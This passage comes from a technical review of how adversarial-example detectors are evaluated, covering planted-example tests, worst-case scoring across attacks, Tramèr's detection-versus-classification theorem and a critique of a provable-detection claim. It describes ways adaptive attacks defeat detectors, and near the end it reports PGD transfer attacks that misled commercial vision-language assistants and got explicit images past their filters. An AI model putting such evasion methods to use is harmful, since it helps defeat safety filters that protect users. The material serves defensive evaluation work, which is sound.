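The planted picture is within the budget and has a different label from the original, so the attack has at least one adversarial example to find. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 pictures and set the pass mark at 0.95. They also scaled the new layer so that its logits had the same range as the original ones. Otherwise, an attack that fails on the real model because the model's logits are very large could pass the test.

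If the test is too easy, any attack will pass it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also tried 400 random points within the budget for each picture and recorded how often at least one worked. They could make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted picture, which leaves fewer other adversarial inputs.

Zimmermann and colleagues showed the effect on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The real model's accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the planted test became harder, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB always succeeded. Even a good attack could fail a test that is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If no setting allows that, or if random search does nearly as well, the attack has failed the test.

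### The version for detectors

When the defense includes a detector, the detector must also accept the planted picture. The test redraws the picture until the detector accepts it, and leaves the detector unchanged. Some attacks copy the features of a normal picture from another class, so the test also gives them reference pictures. These lie outside the budget, pass the detector and belong to the same class as the planted picture.

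An attack that ignores the detector could pass this regular test, because the detector was built for the original classification task and may reject hardly anything in the new one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, where the detector rejects the planted picture. To pass, the attack has to find a picture that changes the label and that the detector rejects.

An attack must pass both the regular test and the inverted one. If an attack ignores the detector and always changes the label, and the detector rejects 30% of the results, the attack scores 0.7 on the regular test and 0.3 on the inverted one. As long as the detector rejects about the same share in both tests, the two scores of such an attack add up to about 1 at most, so the lower one is at most about 0.5.

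The original attack on ML-LOO, the detector that coped best with mixed confidence levels, targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 and 0.63. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also imitates the features of a normal picture. This attack scored 0.99 on the planted test and reduced the real system's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12% at a 5% false positive rate.

### Eleven failures out of thirteen

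Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. The eleven include all three detectors in the set: ML-LOO, the honeypot defence and The Odds are Odd. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven.

Besides ML-LOO, the test exposed one previously unbroken defence, by Sarkar and colleagues. Its original attack scored 0.04 on the planted test. The code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change, so the model behaved differently during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

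Eleven out of thirteen isn't an estimate of how common bad evaluations are, because all thirteen turned out to have flawed ones. It shows how often the test recognises a flawed evaluation, and the two it missed are instructive:

- The attack on EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, worked properly but had the wrong instructions. It moved each picture away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted test can't reveal this error because its classifier starts out right on every picture.
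- For a defence by Zhang and Wang, random search solved the planted test more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner pictures. A pass meant very little.

A standard attack needs the same check. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) tested a partly random defence with AutoAttack, and at the end with AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers, on 128 pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) then applied the planted test to the original evaluation code, and the code passed only 60% of the time. The defence's randomness had put large spikes in the loss, and an attack that averaged over the randomness broke the defence.

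### What passing does not prove

An attack that passes the test can solve a problem similar to the real one, but it could still fail on the original model, which has a different last layer and usually more classes. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test for networks whose last layer is linear. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need its own version, and some classifiers based on generative models may have no workable version.

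A failed test means that the original evaluation gives little reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. For four of the thirteen defences, even the improved attacks scored below 0.95, although they had broken the real models. One of these was the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot defence. The planted test matters only when an attack fails, because anyone can check the inputs that a successful attack found.

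### Several attacks on the same picture

Even if every attack in an evaluation is strong, an average over them can make a detector look much safer than it is. Suppose a detector catches 98%, 97%, 79% and 50% of the examples from four attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on all 100 test pictures. The average detection rate is 81%. The share of pictures on which the detector catches all four versions depends on how the misses overlap:

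| Overlap of the misses | All four versions caught |
|---|---|
| Every miss falls on the 50 pictures where the fourth attack gets through | 50% |
| The misses are independent | 38% |
| No picture has more than one miss | 24% |

The last figure is 100 − (2 + 3 + 21 + 50). An attacker who can try all four attacks and keep whichever version passes will therefore succeed on 50% to 76% of the pictures, compared with an average of 19% across the four attacks. An attacker who has only one attempt and can't test it first will succeed on 50% with the best of the four attacks.

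*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) evaluates detectors by this stricter rule. It groups attacks by distance limit and budget, runs every attack in a group on each picture, and discards the versions that don't fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on a picture only if it catches every remaining version, so the picture's score is in effect the lowest detection score among those versions.

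The groups vary the loss as well as the attack. Besides cross-entropy, Granese and colleagues use two measures of how far the class probabilities move from those of the original picture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance. The fourth loss is Gini impurity:

1 − √(Σ p(i)²)

Gini impurity is highest when all classes are equally likely, so an attack that maximizes it moves towards the decision boundary, whereas one that maximizes cross-entropy pushes past it. Detection performance can depend heavily on which loss the attack uses. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had a mean AUROC of 0.93 with cross-entropy and 0.74 with Gini impurity, while LID had 0.70 and 0.89.

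The table gives MEAD results for five detectors. NSS, KDBU and LID were trained on PGD attacks at about 8/255, and the other two used only clean images. The cross-entropy column is the mean of the published averages for the four groups of attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, and a group with small rotations and shifts).

| Detector | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy only | CIFAR-10, all losses | Clean pictures rejected to catch 95% | MNIST, all losses |
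|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.75 | 0.72 | 66% | 0.91 |
| LID | 0.77 | 0.64 | 82% | 0.85 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.79 | 0.66 | 74% | 0.73 |
| MagNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 70% | 0.93 |
| KDBU | 0.68 | 0.53 | 95% | 0.52 |

Changing the losses lowers the scores of KDBU, LID and feature squeezing by 0.13 to 0.15 and moves NSS from third place to first. The drop from ordinary scoring may be larger, because the scores in the cross-entropy column already require the detector to catch several ℓ∞ attacks at once. The averages also include ℓ∞ budgets as high as half the pixel range, and perturbations that large are far too visible for most purposes.

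### Reading a worst-case score

The chance level is different under MEAD. If a detector gives every version an independent random score, the AUROC is the probability that the clean picture has the lowest score. With k successful versions, that is 1/(k + 1), or 0.2 for four versions and 0.08 for twelve. Granese and colleagues call KDBU worse than a random detector in most settings, but this holds only if the random detector gives all versions of a picture the same score. Because the chance level can depend on k, AUROCs for groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

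A detector's MEAD score can be higher than its score on one of MEAD's own attacks. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.735 on ℓ1 attacks with Gini impurity alone and 0.754 with all four losses. Attacks with Gini impurity often fail, and the pictures on which they fail are left out of their score. MEAD includes such a picture if another loss succeeds, and the detector may catch that version easily. To avoid this, a tester can report the share of all test pictures for which at least one version fools the classifier and gets past the detector. At a fixed threshold, adding attacks can't lower this number.

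*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) reports separate scores for each attack, which show that a high average can hide a failure on one of them. At a budget of 0.125, or about 32/255, the NSS detector has an AUROC of at least 0.99 on twelve combinations of attack and loss, but 0.094 on the thirteenth, Square. Its mean is 0.93, and its worst-case score for the whole group is also 0.094.

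### Combining detectors

The same 2024 paper proposes a way to combine detectors that are each good at detecting only one attack. It uses four small networks that take only the classifier's logits as input, each trained on PGD with a different one of the four losses. For every picture, the method mixes their outputs so that the result is as close as possible to whichever output is farthest from it. This makes it much harder for the other detectors to cancel out a single confident detection. If three detectors put the probability of an attack at 0.01 and the fourth puts it at 0.99, a plain average gives 0.26, but the mixture gives 0.5 because the three low outputs together count no more than one.

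The combination reached an AUROC of 0.889 on the group of attacks where NSS scored 0.094. It also did better than NSS on DeepFool (0.82 against 0.57) and HopSkipJump (0.86 against 0.66). At the usual budget of about 8/255, it did no better than NSS (0.82 against 0.83), and it would have had to reject 60% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks. It scored only 0.53 on the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack.

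Granese and colleagues argue that attacking several detectors at once should take a great deal of computation, but their own adaptive test gives little support to this. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the detectors, an attack on the classifier and all four detectors together lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.47. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, the AUROC was 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73, so a tester who tried only the largest weight would have thought the defence much stronger.

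### The remaining controls

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack covers only part of this list. Each of its four attacks needs a separate run on all the pictures.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many robustness tests use unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under equal conditions. The settings matter even when the code is good. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images and measured the relative drop in AUROC. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the drop was 64.8% at a step size of 0.01 and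 40.1% at 0.05. Tripling the number of steps in their chosen settings changed the results by at most 4.6 percentage points, which is the kind of evidence a convergence check should provide.

Pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack don't belong among the test's adversarial examples. Yun and colleagues report three rates: how often the attack fools the classifier, how often those successful attacks pass the detector, and how often an attack does both. The test also needs clean pictures, because without them a detector that rejects everything would get a perfect score. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that the test set for AmI, a detector from 2018, contained only adversarial examples.

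The tester should vary the attack's budget and confidence and report the detector's worst result, since the attack that evades a detector most often may be weaker than the standard one.

The tester should choose the false positive rate before seeing any attack results and set the threshold on separate clean pictures. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses limits of 5% and 1% for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training. It also checks whether thresholds set on curated harmless prompts still hold on more realistic ones. With only 200 clean pictures, a 5% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

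In the RAID experiments, Gaussian noise lowered AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while the attack lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8% at the same perturbation budgets. The damage therefore came from the specific changes the attack chose, not just from corrupting the images.

A noise control checks whether an adversarial-example detector is responding to the attack or mostly to noise. The tester adds noise to clean pictures, keeps those that the classifier still gets right, and counts how many the detector rejects. If the detector rejects 90% of PGD pictures and 85% of noisy ones, it is mostly detecting noise. The noise has to be as large as the attack's changes. Eddoubi and colleagues drew Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε and clipped it at ±ε, which gives a Euclidean length of only about 72% of the maximum. Moving every value by +ε or −ε at random would better match an attack that uses nearly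 its whole budget.

### A report form for detector papers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ask evaluators to attack each detector directly, verify the perturbation limits and report the attack's success. The form below adds the other controls.

| Item | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Architecture, clean accuracy and any adversarial training |
| Detector training | Attacks, budgets and networks that supplied the adversarial examples |
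| Threshold | False positive rate chosen in advance, and the rate measured on new clean pictures |
| Attack settings | Code and version, loss, steps, step size, restarts, distance limit and budget |
| Range of attacks | Each part of AutoAttack separately, plus at least one minimal-norm and one decision-based attack |
| Valid examples | Attack success rate and size of the change, measured after saving the picture as an image file |
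| Detection | AUROC and detection rate for each attack, on successful examples only |
| Sweeps | Results for each budget and confidence level, including the worst |
| Worst case per picture | Share of all test pictures with at least one version that fools the classifier and passes the detector |
| Noise control | Share of noisy but correctly classified pictures that the detector rejects |
| Adaptive attack | Objective, all weights tried, treatment of gradients, and joint success rate |
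| Attack strength | Scores on the regular and inverted planted tests, the random-search score, and the effect of more steps |
| Sample size | Number of clean and adversarial pictures, and the margin of error |

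## What a truly robust detector would imply

A reader can check a detector's claimed robustness without running any attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to every change up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Researchers have tested classifiers' robustness much more thoroughly than detectors', so if the implied classifier would be far better than any known one, the detector is probably less robust than its test suggested.

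### From a detector to a classifier

In this theorem, a detector is the complete system: a classifier that can also reject its input. It has two error rates:

- α is the share of clean pictures that the system mislabels or rejects.
- β is the share of pictures for which the system either fails on the clean version or accepts at least one input within ε and gives it a wrong label.

Rejecting an altered picture counts as a success, but rejecting a clean one counts as an error. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. It mislabels at most α of clean pictures, and an attacker limited to ε/2 can fool it on at most β of all pictures. The classifier takes three steps:

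1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and return that label.
3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a picture x that the detector handles correctly, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because the clean picture x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but

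d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ also lies in the region where every accepted input gets the right label.

Suppose the input is a single number, with a clean value of 0.50 and an ε of 0.10. The detector accepts values from 0.48 to 0.52 as class A, rejects all other values from 0.40 to 0.60, and accepts anything above 0.60 as class B. If an attacker moves the input by ε/2, to 0.55, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within ε/2 of that input, from 0.50 to 0.60, and returns class A because every accepted value in that range belongs to class A. If the attacker moved the input to 0.57 instead, the search would reach 0.62 and might return class B, so the classifier is only guaranteed to be correct for changes of up to ε/2.

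The proof doesn't work for pictures whose clean versions the detector rejects. For these, the search may find nothing, or only an input with a wrong label. These pictures already count towards β, so the bound still holds, but a detector that rejects 5% of clean pictures has a β of at least 5%.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that many by choosing the nearest valid message.

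### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem also has a converse. Suppose an attacker limited to changes of size ε/2 can fool a classifier on at most a fraction β of pictures. The classifier can then be turned into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input and searches within ε/2 of that input for anything the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if such a point exists and accepts it otherwise.

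If the classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of a picture x, the detector accepts x because its search finds no other label. If the detector also accepts an altered version x̂ up to ε away, then every point within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label is correct and matches the label of x̂, which must therefore be correct too.

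This direction reduces accuracy on clean pictures to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean picture that has a differently labelled input within ε/2.

### A detector claimed robust at 8/255

Tramèr gives the example of a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Such a detector would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget, so the claim would mean a large, unreported advance in classification.

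The record has risen since. RobustBench now lists a best robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, for a classifier that gets 93.68% of clean pictures right. It doesn't list accuracy at 4/255, but the figure for this classifier must lie between those two numbers. The classifier behind the 79% probably had a robust accuracy of about 64% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of about 88.5%, so halving the budget recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack. If the same share were recovered for the current leader, its accuracy at 4/255 would be roughly 86%.

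By the converse, such a classifier would also give a slow detector with a robust accuracy of about 86% at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the classifier alone. Tramèr concludes that a rejection option doesn't help robustness much, but a gain of about 12 percentage points would still be useful if a detector could achieve it at a reasonable speed.

To apply the check, a reader needs a robust accuracy for the whole system. If a paper gives only separate error rates, Tramèr uses a cautious lower bound:

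robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error on clean pictures)

Yun and colleagues' AUROC of 0.9999 on static AutoAttack guarantees a threshold with at most about 1% false positives and 1% misses on that attack. If those rates held against all attacks, the bound would turn a classifier with 94% accuracy on clean images into one with 92% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would be a record. This makes it much less surprising that the adaptive attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the images.

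Their claim of about 93% for a detector in front of a hardened classifier passes the check more easily. That figure covers only pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the attack beats the system on 6.3% of all pictures, and false rejections remove up to another 5%. That leaves a robust accuracy of at least 78.7%, which is below the estimate for the best classifier at half of 8/255. The check gives no reason to disbelieve the result, but it can't confirm that the attack was strong enough.

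### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows seven of the 14, all of which appeared in earlier tests.

| Detector | Dataset and distance limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the distance | Best known classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
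| NIC | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| KDBU | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case, so not all 12 explicitly claimed too much. The sample also isn't random, because Tramèr could use only papers whose scores could be converted, which excluded those that reported only an AUROC.

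The JTLA paper tests its detector against adaptive attacks. On MNIST, it allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of 8.9 and reports that the detector misses at most 5% of attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should reject, so the attack in the paper must have been weak.

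The check can miss false claims if they are modest. "The Odds are Odd" passed it because its claim implied a robust accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that existing classifiers had reached, but a later adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Limits of the argument

Tramèr's theorem is compatible with robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so a robust classifier is presumably possible, and by the theorem's converse so is a robust detector. The theorem implies only that progress on one should come with progress on the other, unless the two differ greatly in how much computation they require.

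The search could take an enormous amount of computation. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which makes about 10^2931 candidates. A gradient search might find one quickly, since any candidate the detector accepts will do, but this isn't guaranteed. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody could build an equally fast classifier from it. The slow classifier wouldn't qualify for RobustBench's ranking, which excludes classifiers that run an optimisation for every picture.

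Tramèr argues that an implausibly robust classifier should surprise us even if it is slow, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Schmidt and colleagues proved for one artificial task that robustness needs more data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on its own training images and fails only on new ones.

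Later results weaken this argument a little. The current leader on RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images, and the ranking lists it as using no extra data. The best comparable entry from 2021 used 100 million synthetic images and reached 66.10%. The current leader improved on that by more than seven points without new real photographs, probably in large part through more computation. But it needed that computation during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier would need it every time it labelled a picture.

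There are also theoretical reasons to take slow defences seriously. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that attacking a classifier built from ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, is NP-hard, but that ensuring its robustness during training belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder still. Their proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, reverses this order by running while the classifier is in use. Running the defence is NP-hard, and attacking it is in the harder class. These results concern the hardest cases and may be a poor guide to typical ones. Attacking an undefended classifier is NP-hard in the same sense, yet AutoAttack succeeds against one almost every time.

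The theorem also applies only to worst-case changes within a fixed distance, so a detector that catches every picture from one particular attack implies nothing about classifiers. The distance must be a metric, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, because the proof adds two distances together. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, since researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which isn't a metric.

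### Certified detectors

For each picture it covers, a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed. A better attack can't lower its robust accuracy, so it is a good test of whether the factor of two holds in practice.

Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so the converse implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The actual detector, which is fast, reached 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

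Tramèr warns that the theorem is less informative for certified defences, despite the impressive match. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every input within the perturbation limit, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier were far better than the known ones.

These guarantees also greatly reduce accuracy. One certified classifier on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, but it gets only 44.73% of clean pictures right. The leading uncertified classifier more than doubles both figures.

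### A claim of provable detection

In October 2026, Kaul, Babar and colleagues at Fujitsu claimed the first guarantees of when detection must succeed, in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their method compares the list of features that the classifier computes from a picture with a copy of the picture in which every pixel value is rounded to a prime number. With two decimal places, for example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, and a secret bit for that position determines whether it is rounded down to 37 or up to 41.

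An attack should change a picture's features a lot but its rounded version very little. The detector finds the picture's nearest neighbours among clean pictures twice, once using the features and once using the rounded version. It then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how differently the two groups are arranged. Computing it involves pairing up their points as well as possible and comparing the distances within one group with those within the other.

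The main theorem gives a minimum for the gap in this measure between a clean picture and its altered version. But the minimum is the largest of three numbers, one of which is zero, so the theorem can be true even when there is no gap. A second result shows that if the gap is positive and the detector estimates the distance accurately enough, a threshold in the middle of the gap will rarely misclassify a picture. Neither result shows that the gap is positive for a real classifier.

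Kaul and colleagues argue that the gap grows with the square of the perturbation budget when images have many pixels. This doesn't follow from their explicit bound, in which a larger budget shrinks the guaranteed separation until it reaches zero.

The assumptions are also a poor fit for an attacker. One limits how far a perturbation moves the features on average, but an attacker looks for exceptions. Guaranteed detection would also require a minimum movement, and the assumption sets only a maximum. Another assumption is that the altered picture keeps the same nearest neighbours as the clean one, which is hard to reconcile with the detector's premise that an adversarial picture moves into the neighbourhood of the wrong class.

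The theorem concerns a threshold on a single distance between groups of near neighbours, but the detector tested in the experiments is a support vector machine trained on six features, three of which describe distant reference points that the theory doesn't cover. Its accuracy on four attacks was 97% to 98% with all six features, and 63% to 76% with only the three local ones.

The attacker in the adaptive tests knows the system's design but not the secret bits, and averages over guesses of them. Detection accuracy under these attacks was 84% to 90%. The attacks were probably too weak to show much, because they tried to keep the altered picture's features close to the clean picture's. The classifier computes its label from those same features, so keeping them close works against fooling it. An attacker would do better to imitate a normal picture of the wrong class, as the successful attack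 on ML-LOO did.

The secret may also add little protection. With four decimal places, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a secret bit moves a pixel value by at most 0.0036, which is less than the gap between adjacent levels in a 256-level image file. Accuracy stayed near 95% when Kaul and colleagues varied the number of decimal places from three to eight. With eight, the rounding changes a value by at most about two millionths, so the primes and the secret can hardly explain the result. But evenly spaced rounding levels gave an accuracy of only 62%, compared with 94% for primes, which is puzzling if the primes matter so little.

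On static AutoAttack at 8/255, the system decided correctly on 94.1% of inputs, either by catching an adversarial picture or by accepting a clean one and labelling it correctly. If half the inputs were adversarial, this figure and the 96.6% detection rate give a robust accuracy of at least 88%. If that accuracy held against all attacks, it would imply a classifier slightly better than the best known one is estimated to be.

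Tramèr's proof doesn't carry over to security that depends on a secret. The classifier in the proof uses the secret in its search, so it might find a wrongly labelled input that an attacker without the secret would never find. The theorem applies in full to an attacker who has the secret, and Kaul and colleagues report no test against such an attacker.

### Detection against weaker attackers

Many attackers will just run public code. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes attacks on commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The attacks used a technique from 2016, running plain PGD against several freely available CLIP models at once, and the resulting pictures also misled the commercial systems. Across six models, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in tests that changed a person's apparent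 identity or got explicit images past a filter.

A detector trained on pictures like these could well catch people who use the same tools unchanged. The training set should include attacks computed on many different models, because LID missed nearly all attacks computed on a slightly different network. Filters for language-model inputs have likewise done worse on adaptive tests than on static ones.

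An attacker can often test images privately first, for example through a developer account. If the service rejects suspicious images immediately, the attacker learns which ones fail. The service can make this testing harder by flagging images silently and acting later, but the damage may be done by then.

Even a poor detector can make attacks that need many queries harder. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary pictures and 5% of an attacker's queries, which would make it nearly useless for judging a single picture. After 1,000 queries, an ordinary user has about 10 flags and the attacker about 50. If the flags are roughly independent, a service that counts them per account can easily tell the two apart. The attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but this takes effort and is less effective if the service compares queries across accounts.

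Logging puts the fewest demands on a detector, since a false alarm doesn't block anyone. The alarms still have to be rare enough for people to review. Suppose a service receives a million clean pictures and 100 adversarial ones a day, and its detector catches half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reviewers then get 1,050 pictures a day, of which 50 are real attacks.

A service that keeps the pictures can also recheck them later with a new detector. The attacker chose each picture before that detector existed and can't change it now. Rechecking won't prevent the original harm, but it can reveal which accounts were involved and supply real attacks for testing the next detector.
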